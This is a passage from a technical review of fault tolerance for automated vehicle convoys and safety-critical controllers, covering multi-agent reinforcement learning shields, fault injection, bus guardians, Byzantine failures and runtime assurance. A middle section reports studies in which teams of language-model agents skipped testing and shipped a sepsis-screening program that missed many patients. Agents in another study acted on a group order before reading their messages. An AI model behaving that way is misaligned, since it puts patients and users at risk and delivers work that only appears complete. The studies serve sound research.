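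Different networks also provide little protection if they all receive the same bad data. Using a camera, a laser scanner and a radar reduces this risk, and systems that combine them often assume the sensors degrade independently. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) considers this reasonable when low sun blinds a camera but leaves the radar working. It warns that the assumption can fail when software delays or freezes the data before the system combines it. Even differently trained versions would then all receive an outdated picture of the road.

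## Experiments with groups of learned controllers

Each controller in a convoy has its own job, and its actions change the conditions in which the others work, whereas the versions in a voting system all receive the same input and should give the same answer. Researchers study groups like convoys mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward or penalty after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to improve the total. Nearly all of these experiments take place in simulation.

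### Shields

A controller that pays a cost for every crash usually learns to crash less often, but it may never stop crashing altogether. A shield is a filter that permits only actions that leave some way of staying safe for ever. Given a model with a finite number of states, a program can compute one as follows:

1. Mark every unsafe state as lost.
2. Mark any other state as lost if every available action might lead from it to a lost state.
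3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no more states.
4. In each remaining state, permit only the actions that cannot lead to a lost state.

For example, if a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, is 5 metres behind a stationary car, and can brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it will crash, so step 2 eventually marks its state as lost. A shield would have forced the car to brake earlier. A shield works with any controller, including one that is still learning.

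The main obstacle is the number of states. Three cars in a line have three speeds and two gaps, and if each can take 100 values, the model has 10 billion states. A model of a single follower, with two speeds and one gap, has only a million. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore computed a separate shield for each car.

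The simulated convoy has ten cars, numbered here from the front. The leader changes speed at random. Once a second, each follower brakes or accelerates at 2 metres per second squared or holds its speed. It observes only its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, which must stay between 0 and 200 metres. Cars that collide stop and no longer respond to their controllers.

At first, no shield exists for most of these cars. Car 4, for example, cannot stop car 5 from hitting it, and after a collision it can no longer control its gap to car 3, so step 2 marks every state as lost. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let car 4's shield assume that car 5 never hits it, which car 5's shield guarantees. Car 10 has no car behind it, so its shield needs no such assumption. Each guarantee depends on the one from the car behind, starting with car 10, so the contracts are not circular.

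One shield, computed in 6.5 seconds, serves all nine followers. The researchers also tried to compute a central shield for only three cars, but stopped after 12 hours with less than 3 per cent of the computation complete. When they cut the largest permitted gap from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds.

### Training in order

The researchers train the controllers from front to back, although the shields rely on one another from back to front. Once car 3 cannot hit car 2, car 2's situation depends only on the leader, so they train car 2 first, fix its behaviour, train car 3 behind it, and continue down the line. Each controller then trains on the same distribution of situations that it will meet in the finished convoy. Retraining car 2 later removes this advantage for the cars behind it, though their shields still keep them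 safe.

An agent's cost in this experiment is the sum of its gaps over 100 seconds, because shorter gaps use the road better. Divided among nine followers, the reported totals give these average gaps:

| Method | Total cost | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 71,871 | About 80 m |
| Shields, cars trained in order | 26,435 | About 29 m |
| Best result of MAPPO, without shields | 16,854 | About 19 m |

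MAPPO, a standard method for training several agents together, received a penalty of 1,600 for each step in an unsafe state, but its best policy still kept the cars close together, at some risk of a crash. Its results varied widely, and many policies scored over 100,000, where lower is better. A single shielded policy that chose actions for all the cars did little better than random, probably because it had too many combinations to explore.

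The second case study is a chemical plant in which ten tanks feed one another and two consumers. Each controller opens and closes its own tank's inflows but cannot stop the outflows. No tank may overflow, and the two that supply the consumers must never run empty. The controller for one of those two can't guarantee this alone, because the tank's outside supplier cannot meet the highest possible demand. The researchers added a requirement that no tank may run empty, so that each tank has a reliable supply. Training in order achieved a cost of 172, compared with 292 for central training and 291 for MAPPO.

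Brorholt and colleagues wrote these guarantees by hand and describe finding them as "an art". The proof applies to a model with exact sensors and a limited set of speeds and gaps. It rules out collisions but does not establish string stability, so a disturbance could still grow along the convoy.

Separate shields can also be too cautious. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an abstract example that fits two cars at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge, which is unsafe only if both enter. If each car's shield must guarantee safety whatever the other car does, neither can enter. If one car's shield commits it to waiting, the other can cross. Adalat and colleagues certify a complete set of such commitments at once, so agents may rely on each other's commitments even when the dependence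 is circular. A learning program then chooses the certified set that earns the most reward.

### Traffic lights and power storage

Shields prevent a local action from causing a disaster, but a network can perform badly without entering an unsafe state. *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (Ding and Pournaras, 2026) describes how traffic lights that clear their own queues can spread congestion. Suppose one set of lights releases 20 cars a minute into an empty road that holds 30, and the next set lets only 15 a minute leave. The first queue shrinks, so that controller earns its reward, but after six minutes the road is full and traffic backs up into the first junction. The controller there measures only a growing queue, so it cannot determine whether its own timing or the next set of lights is responsible.

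In *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025) tested learned traffic-light controllers on simulated road networks. Their program blocked lanes at random, and the simulated drivers slowed down, changed lanes or took another route once they learned of the blockage. Controllers that learned independently trained quickly and did well in stable traffic, but their performance fell sharply when lanes closed. Methods with a hierarchy of coordination tended to be steadier in large, irregular networks but trained more slowly. Training with blockages helped only if the controllers also received information about them.

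In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran more than 82,000 experiments on controllers for traffic lights, grid voltage, robot hands and drones. They corrupted either the agents' observations or their actions, disturbing all the agents slightly or one agent twice as strongly. Under mild disturbances, groups that performed well in ideal conditions also tended to cope better, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. A group that tolerated small errors in every agent's actions could still fail when one agent received bad observations. Engineers therefore can't treat a successful test with one kind of fault as evidence that the group will withstand another.

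Some networks lose little when controllers fail. *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events* reports on learned agents that manage energy storage in a small power grid. The 2026 study gives these average operating costs:

| Controllers | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Several agents, all working | $35.18 |
| Several agents, one failed | $37.16 |
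| Several agents, three failed | $37.95 |
| One agent controlling all the storage | $37.71 |

Even with three failures, the cost rose by only 8 per cent, to about the level of a single working controller. Failures do less harm in storage than in a convoy, because one battery can often supply what another does not, while car 4 cannot brake for car 3.

### Language-model agents that share a resource

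Groups of language-model agents provide evidence from a different setting, in which the agents reason in words and send one another messages. Researchers can change how a group is organised while keeping the model the same.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one coordinator, which served every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Their 77 scenarios covered four kinds of shared resource. In three of them, the model Claude Opus 5 produced these results:

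| Resource and measure | Coordinator | Separate agents that exchange messages | The same, with the best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | Above the coordinator for 4 and 8 users |
| Queue for merging code: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

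Larger groups left more of the work to a few members. As groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent with GPT-5.6-sol.

The researchers used a different remedy in each setting. For the budget, they added a lead agent and told it to rank jobs by value. For the queue, they told the agents the order of priority and had the lead drop the last item. In the clinic, they told the agents to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from any caller and make the booking before ending the call. The last column shows that much of the original gap came from missing rules about priorities and procedure. It does not show that teams are better, because the coordinator did not receive the clinic instructions.

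In the fourth setting, agents placed a group order that had to respect one user's special request. Somebody had sent the request to the ordering agent in at least 94 per cent of completed orders, but the agent had received it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent. The researchers then reran failed cases with Opus 5. The order respected the request in 45.5 per cent of plain reruns, in 47.4 per cent when only a lead could place the order, and in 73.1 per cent when software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

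Identical agents can also fail by making the same choice. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) had groups of nine agents choose between two resources, A and B. A group completed all eight jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. When every agent in a group saw the same number in its instructions, 17 of 24 groups using the model Sol sent every request to A, and none of the 24 completed all eight jobs. When the agents in each group saw different numbers, nine groups completed all eight, although the overall share of requests for A hardly changed. The shared number had led agents to make the same choice, much as a shared training set can make controllers fail together.

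### Agents that check less in a team

Paliskara and colleagues' agents served users with competing interests, but *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that agents with a common goal could also do worse in a team. The researchers asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program's goals were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so the budget allowed 14 treatments among the 100 test patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Because no program could meet both goals, the experiment measured how far the agents sacrificed safety to save money.

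With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the last two. On a second task, a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. An engineer therefore could not have predicted a team's behaviour from the model alone.

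The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across all models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. This is a statistical association, and the model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's result, although it had to quote evidence for every label. For the recommender, the explanation held consistently for only one model.

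The sepsis score was 26 points higher than the ordinary team's when one agent was responsible for the safety of the whole program and had authority to change any part of it. A written safety specification added 15 points, and the two together added 32. Group chat, mutual review and telling every agent that it was responsible did not reliably close the gap. All five models were Claude models.

### What carries over to embedded controllers

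Of these results, the shields transfer most directly to real convoys, because the proof covers any convoy that behaves as the model assumes. The performance figures depend much more on the simulators. Learned controllers have been tested in the real world, but those tests don't necessarily test joint training. The 100-vehicle motorway test, for example, used scaled-up versions of single-agent methods (Jang and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*).

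The percentages for language-model agents are of little use for predicting how a neural network in a car will behave. That network computes a command ten times a second and has no option of leaving the work to a neighbour. But it can still act before a message arrives. Blocking the action until the message arrives worked for group orders but could be dangerous in a moving car, so the controller needs a safe response to missing information.

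Srinivasan and colleagues' results apply more to how engineers build controllers. Their agents wrote separate modules of one program, and coding agents can divide a control system's software the same way. Human teams can also fail to test the parts together, as when Ariane 5's engineers left the real inertial units out of their closed-loop simulations. In the convoy, each supplier may test its own car thoroughly while nobody tests how a disturbance grows from car 2 to car 5. The experiments suggest making one person or agent responsible for that test, with the authority to change any supplier's controller.

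## Fault injection and the isolation of faulty components

Engineers use fault injection to learn what happens when one part of the assembled convoy breaks, which a test with sound parts does not show. They break a part on purpose and watch whether the damage spreads. Voting and agreement work only while the number of faulty units stays within a limit, and a single fault can exceed that limit if it disables neighbouring units.

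### Containment regions

A fault containment region is a part of a system built so that a fault inside it cannot damage components outside it. Butler (2008), in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, instead defines it as a subsystem that operates correctly whatever fault occurs elsewhere. He requires regions to be physically separated to limit the effect of an impact, electrically isolated to stop a lightning surge, and separately powered so that one failed supply does not stop everything.

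Older aircraft had this separation almost by default, because the autopilot and the automatic throttle each had their own computers. Rushby (2003), in *A Comparison of Bus Architectures for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, explains that newer aircraft share computers and wiring to save money, so designers have to deliberately rebuild the barriers between functions. If the barriers work, an automatic throttle that passed its tests alone will perform identically when it shares a system with an automatic landing function and a coffee maker.

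Rushby divides the guarantee into two parts. Designers must prove a theorem of the form "enough nonfaulty components implies correct operation", and they must show from failure rates that enough components will be working. The second part assumes that regions fail independently. The target for a communication system that serves several critical aircraft functions is less than one failure in 10 billion hours, a tenth of the rate allowed for each function.

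Redundant components can easily lose their independence. In *Murphy Was an Optimist*, Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, describes a military system with three redundant trays of electronics in one enclosure. A capacitor in one tray exploded, and pieces of its plastic case pierced and disabled the other two.

In another of his cases, a customer wanted transformers between two boxes to stop faults from spreading. A transformer blocks a constant voltage, and the customer assumed that a broken output would stick at one value. During a laboratory test, an output circuit received a stuck input, but its short-circuit protection kept switching it off and on. This produced a signal that alternated 174,000 times a second, which a transformer can pass. The signal could have disabled the second box, but the engineers had added a circuit there to block arbitrary noise.

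Driscoll argues that designers wrongly dismiss such failures because they have never seen one. He estimates that a designer 20 years into a career has less than 5,000 hours of hands-on experience with real systems. By the 3/n rule, even 5,000 hours without a given failure would only show that it occurs less often than about once in 1,700 hours.

### Time slots and bus guardians

Regions still have to exchange data, usually over a bus, a communication channel that several devices share. On an event-triggered bus, a device transmits when something happens. If two devices on a Controller Area Network try to transmit at once, the message with the lower number goes first. A faulty device that keeps sending low-numbered messages can therefore hold up the others.

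A time-triggered bus gives each device fixed slots in a repeating schedule. If ten devices in car 3 each have a one-millisecond slot, the radar can transmit every 10 milliseconds, however much the others have to send. Messages need no sender's address because the slot identifies the sender, so a faulty device can't be mistaken for another by sending the wrong address. Kopetz and Bauer, in *The Time-Triggered Architecture*, add that a shared time base allows prompt detection of errors. For example, an empty slot soon shows that a device has stopped.

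The devices have to agree on the time. With only two clocks, a disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. For the most demanding kinds of fault, tolerating one faulty clock requires at least four clocks in total, as the 3f + 1 theorem suggests for f = 1.

A schedule does not restrain a device that ignores it. The worst case is the "babbling idiot", a device that transmits constantly and blocks the whole bus. Designers add a bus guardian, a separate component that knows the schedule and lets a device transmit only in its own slots. Rushby compared four designs, one of which had two versions:

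| Bus | Use in 2003 | Location of the guardian |
|---|---|---|
| SAFEbus | Boeing 777 cockpit displays and data links | Each bus interface has a twin, and each controls the other's access |
| Time-Triggered Architecture, bus version | Cars, aircraft engines, cabin pressure | Between each device's interface and the shared wires |
| Time-Triggered Architecture, star version | Planned next generation | In a central hub, with a duplicate |
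| SPIDER | NASA research | In the units that connect the interfaces |
| FlexRay | Cars, in development | Beside each interface |

SAFEbus was the most mature of these and the most expensive, because it duplicates a complex interface at every device. A hub spreads the cost of a guardian over many devices. It also withstands local damage better than a bus, where all the redundant wires come close together at every device and an explosion there could cut them all.

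Car makers often accept less independence than aircraft makers. They may put a guardian on the same chip as the interface it restrains, with only the guardian's own clock to separate them. Rushby accepts this if engineers can show that the faults it lets through are harmless, extremely rare or covered by another mechanism.

Guardians are still in use. *Fault Injection Framework for Time Triggered Ethernet* reports that a newer network for aircraft and spacecraft has both guardians and protection against false senders. The paper also proposes a way to test different vendors' versions of the network by injecting faults.

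### A communication chip under radiation

The best-documented fault injection on a time-triggered bus tested TTP/C, the protocol of the Time-Triggered Architecture. In *Heavy-ion Fault Injection in the Time-triggered Communication Protocol*, Sivencrona, Johannessen and colleagues (2003) built clusters of four and five devices and exposed one device's communication chip to heavy ions, which randomly flipped bits in its registers and memory. Faults in that device could disrupt working devices and endanger the whole cluster.

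NASA's *Test Stories* reports many thousands of runs and several system failures caused by Byzantine faults. These results show that a single damaged chip can produce such faults, but they don't give a failure rate for normal service, since the researchers irradiated the chip on purpose.

Most of the Byzantine failures came from messages sent slightly too early or too late. Sivencrona, Persson and Torin, in *A Membership Agreement Algorithm Detecting and Tolerating Asymmetric Timing Faults*, show how devices can disagree about whether to accept such a message. Suppose devices A to E accept a message only if it arrives within 20 clock ticks of the expected time, and faulty device B transmits 19 ticks late. A and C have clocks that run 2 ticks ahead, so they measure the message as 21 ticks late and reject it. D and E, whose clocks run 2 ticks behind, measure it as 17 ticks late and accept it.

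Every device keeps a list of the members it considers working, and devices with different lists can't read each other's messages. A and C have removed B from their lists, which splits the five devices into a group of two, A and C, and a group of three, B, D and E. The protocol requires any device in the minority to stop transmitting, so A and C stop even though they work perfectly, and B stays in the network.

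If the timing fault is brief, A and C can rejoin and the cluster recovers. In several runs the fault persisted, and B went on dividing the remaining devices until the system failed. TTP/C's clock synchronisation could have tolerated the bad timing, but it relied on the membership lists, which could not, so two mechanisms that each handled their own task failed in combination. In *Protocol Membership in Dependable Distributed Communication Systems*, Sivencrona, Johannessen and Torin (2003) partly blame overly strict membership rules.

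Engineers tried several remedies. Later chips checked their memory for flipped bits. Sivencrona, Persson and Torin proposed that devices flag any message 10 to 20 ticks from its expected time, so that they could agree afterwards on which device to expel. In simulations using timing data recorded during the radiation experiments, the cluster stayed synchronised in every case, though it sometimes expelled a working device along with the faulty one.

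The strongest evidence supports the hub. In *Evaluation of Fault Handling of the Time-Triggered Architecture with Bus and Star Topology*, Ademaj, Sivencrona and colleagues (2003) took the radiation and software injections that had spread errors on the bus and repeated them on a star layout, where no errors spread. Pfeifer and von Henke explain why a hub helps in *Modular Formal Analysis of the Central Guardian in the Time-Triggered Architecture*. TTP/C relies on an optimistic assumption about how devices fail, and the central guardian guarantees that assumption by turning arbitrary failures into ones it covers. The guardian in turn relies on the assumption that its own faults are detectable, which, according to NASA, engineers have to confirm by exhaustive testing.

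### Disagreement in the Shuttle and an airliner

In *Real System Failures*, Driscoll (2012) collected cases for NASA to show how varied the failures of dependable electronics can be, not how common each kind is.

On 13 May 2008, while a Space Shuttle was loading fuel for mission STS-124, one of its four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the others, and the launch team had to stop the countdown. During troubleshooting the last two also began to disagree with each other, so no two computers agreed.

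All four of the spacecraft's computers were working. The fault was a cracked diode, a part that lets current flow only one way, in a box that sent data to them. The crack made the diode behave like a capacitor, which weakened some of the electrical pulses to the voltage halfway between 0 and 1 that Abadi and Lamport describe. The computers' receivers differed slightly in sensitivity, so the least sensitive one missed pulses first and the others followed as the crack widened.

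NASA notes that four computers were enough to tolerate this fault, but that the programs managing their disagreements did not handle Byzantine faults correctly. Having the 3f + 1 units the theorem requires therefore gives no protection without a correct protocol. Driscoll doubts that the Shuttle's separately written backup software would have helped either. The same kind of failure had occurred in a laboratory more than 20 years earlier, when a technician fitted a data bus with the wrong resistors, which split the computers two against two.

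On 14 June 2020, all three primary flight control computers of an Airbus A330 shut down as the aircraft landed at Taipei. The spoilers, automatic brakes and thrust reversers failed to operate, and the aircraft stopped about ten metres before the end of the runway. Each computer had two channels that checked each other. Taiwan's investigators found that the channels disagreed because they were not synchronised closely enough and so read different input values.

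Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, identifies this as the Byzantine generals problem. Driscoll (2021), in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, agrees and criticises the recommended changes. He expects them to make another such failure less likely, but not to remove its cause or adequately limit its probability.

Having a unit shut itself down when its channels disagree is a good way to contain a fault in that unit. Driscoll considers this safer than letting the other units vote the faulty one out. But if the same conditions trigger the check in every unit, they all shut down, as happened on the A330 and, for a different reason, on Ariane 5.

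Small differences in timing can also lead computers to exclude different sensors, even when all the sensors are working. Suppose two computers in car 3 each take the middle of three gap readings and exclude any sensor that differs from their last result by more than half a metre. One sensor reads 50.45 metres, another reads 49.55, and the third varies between 49.9 and 50.1. A computer that reads the third sensor at 50.1 excludes the lowest sensor, which is 0.55 metres away, while a computer that reads it at 49.9 excludes the highest. The two computers now use different sets of sensors, although every reading is accurate to half a metre. NASA describes this failure in a widely used design that excludes sensors so that the system can tolerate more faults.

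### Programs that share a computer

Engineers use memory protection and fixed time slots to isolate programs that run on the same computer. Memory protection stops a program from writing outside its permitted area. The operating system interrupts a program when its time slot ends, which keeps a program that never finishes from blocking the others.

Memory protection has to be fine enough to separate one component's data from another's. Driscoll describes three routines, A, B and C, on one 16-bit machine. After a trivial change to A, routine B began to misbehave. The fault was in C, which nobody had changed and which testers had tried with every possible input and internal state. Its programmer numbered the bits of a word from 0, but the compiler numbered them from 1 and subtracted 1, so a write to bit 0 went to a word 4,095 places away. The stray write had landed on bits that B did not use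 until the change to A moved B in memory. The machine had memory protection, but its smallest protected area was too large to separate B from the data that C was allowed to change.

The most thorough proofs about memory protection concern seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the program that controls other programs' access to memory and devices). In 2009 its developers completed a computer-checked proof that its C code meets its specification. Later proofs showed that, if engineers set up the access rights correctly, a program cannot alter memory it has no right to access and, under stricter conditions, cannot learn what that memory contains.

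These proofs assume that the hardware works as modelled, that certain start-up and low-level code is correct, and that devices that can write directly to memory are disabled or restrained. A bit flipped by radiation violates the first assumption. The proofs also apply only to particular processor families and kernel settings, so an engineer has to check that they cover the car's computer and its settings. Even on a suitable computer, seL4 would not have protected B from C if the engineers had put both in the same area.

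These isolation proofs also don't limit how long a program waits for shared hardware, which matters when several neural networks use one graphics processor. Suppose car 3's spacing controller needs 40 milliseconds on such a processor, and a camera network that takes 50 milliseconds on an empty road takes 200 in heavy traffic. If the processor completes each job before starting the next, the controller's command may rest on readings 240 milliseconds old. A delay of 200 milliseconds was enough to destabilise the controller that removes 80 per cent of its error at every step. The camera network can therefore make the spacing controller unsafe without overwriting its memory. Fixed time slots would prevent this if the processor can interrupt or divide the camera network's work, but networks running at the same time on separate processors may still delay each other when they fetch data from the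 same memory.

Hardware faults can also alter the network itself. In the common 32-bit format for numbers, one flipped bit can change a weight of 0.5 in very different ways:

| Flipped bit | New weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest bit of the fraction | About 0.50000006 |
| Lowest bit of the exponent | 1 |
| Highest bit of the exponent | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The smallest change is usually harmless, and a simple range check would probably catch the largest. Doubling a weight is more troublesome because the network may still produce commands that look normal.

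### What isolation cannot contain

A guardian checks when a message arrives, and an error-detecting code checks whether it changed on the way, but neither checks whether its contents are true. If car 3's radar measures a gap of 60 metres when the true gap is 52, and sends that number in its proper slot, every mechanism described so far will let it through. Ariane 5's main computer received diagnostic data in this way and used it to steer.

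The receiver can check whether a reading is plausible. A jump from 52 metres to 60 in a tenth of a second would mean that car 2 was pulling away at 80 metres per second, so car 3 can reject it. But if the error grows by 10 centimetres every tenth of a second, it reaches 8 metres after eight seconds and looks like a car pulling away at 1 metre per second. Car 3 would need another source to detect this error, such as the speed that car 2 reports by radio.

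Isolating the devices inside a car also doesn't stop a fault from affecting other cars through the road. Suppose a fault makes car 3 brake and accelerate repeatedly. Its guardian can protect the other devices in car 3, but car 4 still has to respond to car 3's changing speed, and the cars behind may amplify the disturbance. Car 4's contract may still hold, unless the fault makes car 3 hit car 2. Containing a fault on the road therefore requires contracts and gain bounds. Electronic isolation supports the assumption that the components have no other way to affect one another.

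Isolation is hardest when engineers copy the same defect into every fault-containment region. Rushby's fault hypothesis covers only physical faults, such as damage, ageing and interference, and requires designers to exclude design faults by other means, which may be impossible for a learned controller. Four computers with the same weights will all misread the same motorcycle, even if they have separate power, clocks and memory, and one update can install the same defect throughout a fleet.

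Engineers can also inject this fault by loading the same altered weights into all four computers. Conventional software has the same weakness. NASA observes that spacecraft usually have only one primary flight program, even when several computers run copies of it. Its rules for crewed missions therefore require a way to counter hazardous software behaviour during flight.

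## Trials of backup controllers and safety filters

Isolation stops a faulty controller from damaging other components, but the controller can still send a dangerous command to its own brakes or steering. Engineers guard against this with runtime assurance, in which a separate program checks commands during operation and overrides or adjusts them when a safety limit is near. As with shields, they can then retrain the learned controller without repeating the safety proof. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) add in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

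The same paper describes a rescue in service. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at almost 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### The Simplex architecture

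Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, trace the Simplex architecture, a form of runtime assurance, to the problem of testing new controllers on dangerous equipment. The architecture combines an unverified high-performance controller, a simple backup controller that engineers can verify, and a monitor that chooses between them.

The monitor relies on the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. At each time step:

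1. The learned controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the command would produce.
3. The monitor checks whether that state is in the recoverable set.
4. If it is, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over immediately.

If the system starts in the recoverable set and the predictions are right, it stays in it, because approved commands and the backup controller both lead to another recoverable state.

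Engineers can calculate the recoverable set in advance, for example with a barrier certificate. For a complicated system, the monitor can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre until it reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still. Hobbs and colleagues point out that with simulation even the backup can be unverified, because if it fails to find a new safe manoeuvre, the vehicle follows the last one the monitor approved. However, long simulations are more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

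### Why the switch must come early

Suppose car 3 is travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary lorry and must stop at least 2 metres short of it. Its backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared and needs 90 metres to stop the car, so the car is recoverable if the gap is at least 92 metres.

A monitor that checked only the current gap would let the learned controller continue when the gap was 92.1 metres. If that controller accelerated at 2 metres per second squared for a tenth of a second, the car would cover 3 metres and reach 30.2 metres per second. It would then need 91.2 metres to stop but have only 89.1, so it would hit the lorry at about 4.6 metres per second. The monitor instead checks the predicted state, so it permits this acceleration only if the gap is at least 96.2 metres.

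A safety filter makes the same check but adjusts the command instead of replacing it. It applies the command closest to the proposed one that keeps the car recoverable. If the learned controller proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the results are:

| Gap to the lorry | Command after switching | Command after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 96.5 m | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | Accelerate at 2 m/s² |
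| 95 m | Brake at 5 m/s² | Hold the speed |
| 92 m | Brake at 5 m/s² | Brake at 5 m/s² |

Switching between the main controller and its backup can make motion jerky, because control may pass back and forth near the safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues expect filters to avoid this, but Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) warn in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a filter's constraints can also turn on and off repeatedly. A common remedy for repeated switching is to leave the backup in control until the danger has clearly passed, as the F-16 system does.

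A filter can also be left with no acceptable command. Many filters limit how much a safety margin may shrink in the next step, without checking whether the vehicle could stop later. Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026), in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, explain that in dense traffic a car may need to brake harder than it can, and the safety guarantee then no longer holds.

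### The Guardrails flights

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system called Guardrails on the X-62A, a modified F-16. It blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh).

To find h, the system simulates the backup manoeuvre from the current state and takes the smallest safety margin along the way, counting a negative margin as zero. The constant β determines how early the backup gains influence. The backup has 5 per cent of the control when h is 3/β, 37 per cent when h is 1/β, and all of it when h is zero. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees.

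The researchers completed 14 test scenarios over five flights in September 2024. Pilots tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-load, separately and in combination. In one test, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll towards forbidden airspace while Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to the boundary.

Singletary and colleagues report that Guardrails enforced the constraints in all 14 scenarios. The altitude and airspace limits held, but the measured g-load exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. Guardrails kept the commanded g-load within the limits, but the aircraft overshot the command because its real response was more complicated than the model's. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and Guardrails began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor.

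In those flights, the supervised pilot was a human, not an AI. AI programs flew the same aircraft from late 2022 under an older system, which switches instead of blending. According to the aviation news outlet The Air Current, this system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

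The Guardrails flights show that blending can work on a real jet with a simplified model, but they give little evidence of how often it would fail. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample of flights, 14 successes would rule out only failure rates above about 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### When the safety layer uses learned outputs

Designers normally keep learned outputs out of the monitor and backup, because an error in those outputs could defeat the protection. This makes the system more cautious than necessary. In an earlier design called Perception Simplex, a safety layer detects obstacles by applying simple geometry to laser measurements, and it stops the car if the learned system has missed one. The layer has no lane information, so it may also stop for a vehicle parked in the next lane.

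Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, let the safety layer use some learned outputs. The rule depends on how each output relates to the function that the safety layer guards, which here is obstacle detection:

| Learned output | May the safety layer use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feeds obstacle detection nor depends on it, such as lane detection | Yes | An error in obstacle detection cannot reach the safety layer through it |
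| Feeds obstacle detection | No | One error could disable both the detector and its guard |
| Depends on obstacle detection | No | It would create a loop that the analysis does not cover |

The guarantee holds only if the sensors work, the lane estimates are correct, and obstacles are stationary or moving away. If the learned system misses a parked lorry and also misplaces the lane boundary, the laser still detects the lorry, but the safety layer assigns it to the next lane and only releases the throttle, whereas Perception Simplex would have braked. Bansal and colleagues reply, correctly, that wrong lane estimates endanger a car anyway and that neither design guarantees safety in that case. But their formulas show that the new design is more likely to fail than Perception Simplex when obstacle detection and lane estimation are both wrong. If each error has a 50 per cent chance of spreading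 along each link, the probability of system failure is 50 per cent with Perception Simplex, 62.5 per cent with the new design and 75 per cent with no safety layer.

Both errors could also have the same cause, because in the experiment one neural network produced both the lane and obstacle estimates from the same sensor data. The rule doesn't prevent this, since it only excludes outputs that feed or depend on the guarded function.

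In ten simulated runs of each design with an undetected obstacle in the next lane, the car completed its route once with Perception Simplex and seven times when the safety layer had lane information, without any collisions. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the learned system alone crashed every time, and both safety designs stopped the car every time. In a separate simulator, the safety layer sent the position of the missed obstacle to the planner so that it could choose another path, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs. No experiment combined giving lane information to the safety layer with sending obstacle positions to the planner.

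### Choosing among several backups

A single backup restricts the learned controller to states from which that backup can recover. Jäger and colleagues allow several backups, and the learned controller keeps control as long as at least one of them could recover. After switching to a backup, the monitor can also change to a faster one once the faster one can take over.

They tested the idea on a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. Before the trials, a program calculated each backup's recoverable set for different ranges of path curvature. During a run, the monitor used only the sets for the curves ahead, which gave the learned controller more room than a single set covering every possible curve would have.

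In simulations that matched the model, it was enough to look one step of 0.05 seconds ahead. The real robot needed much more warning. In trials on circular tracks, the researchers injected faults into the main controller and recorded these largest deviations from the path:

| Look-ahead | First backup alone | Second backup alone | Both backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.44 m | 9.46 m | 10.82 m |
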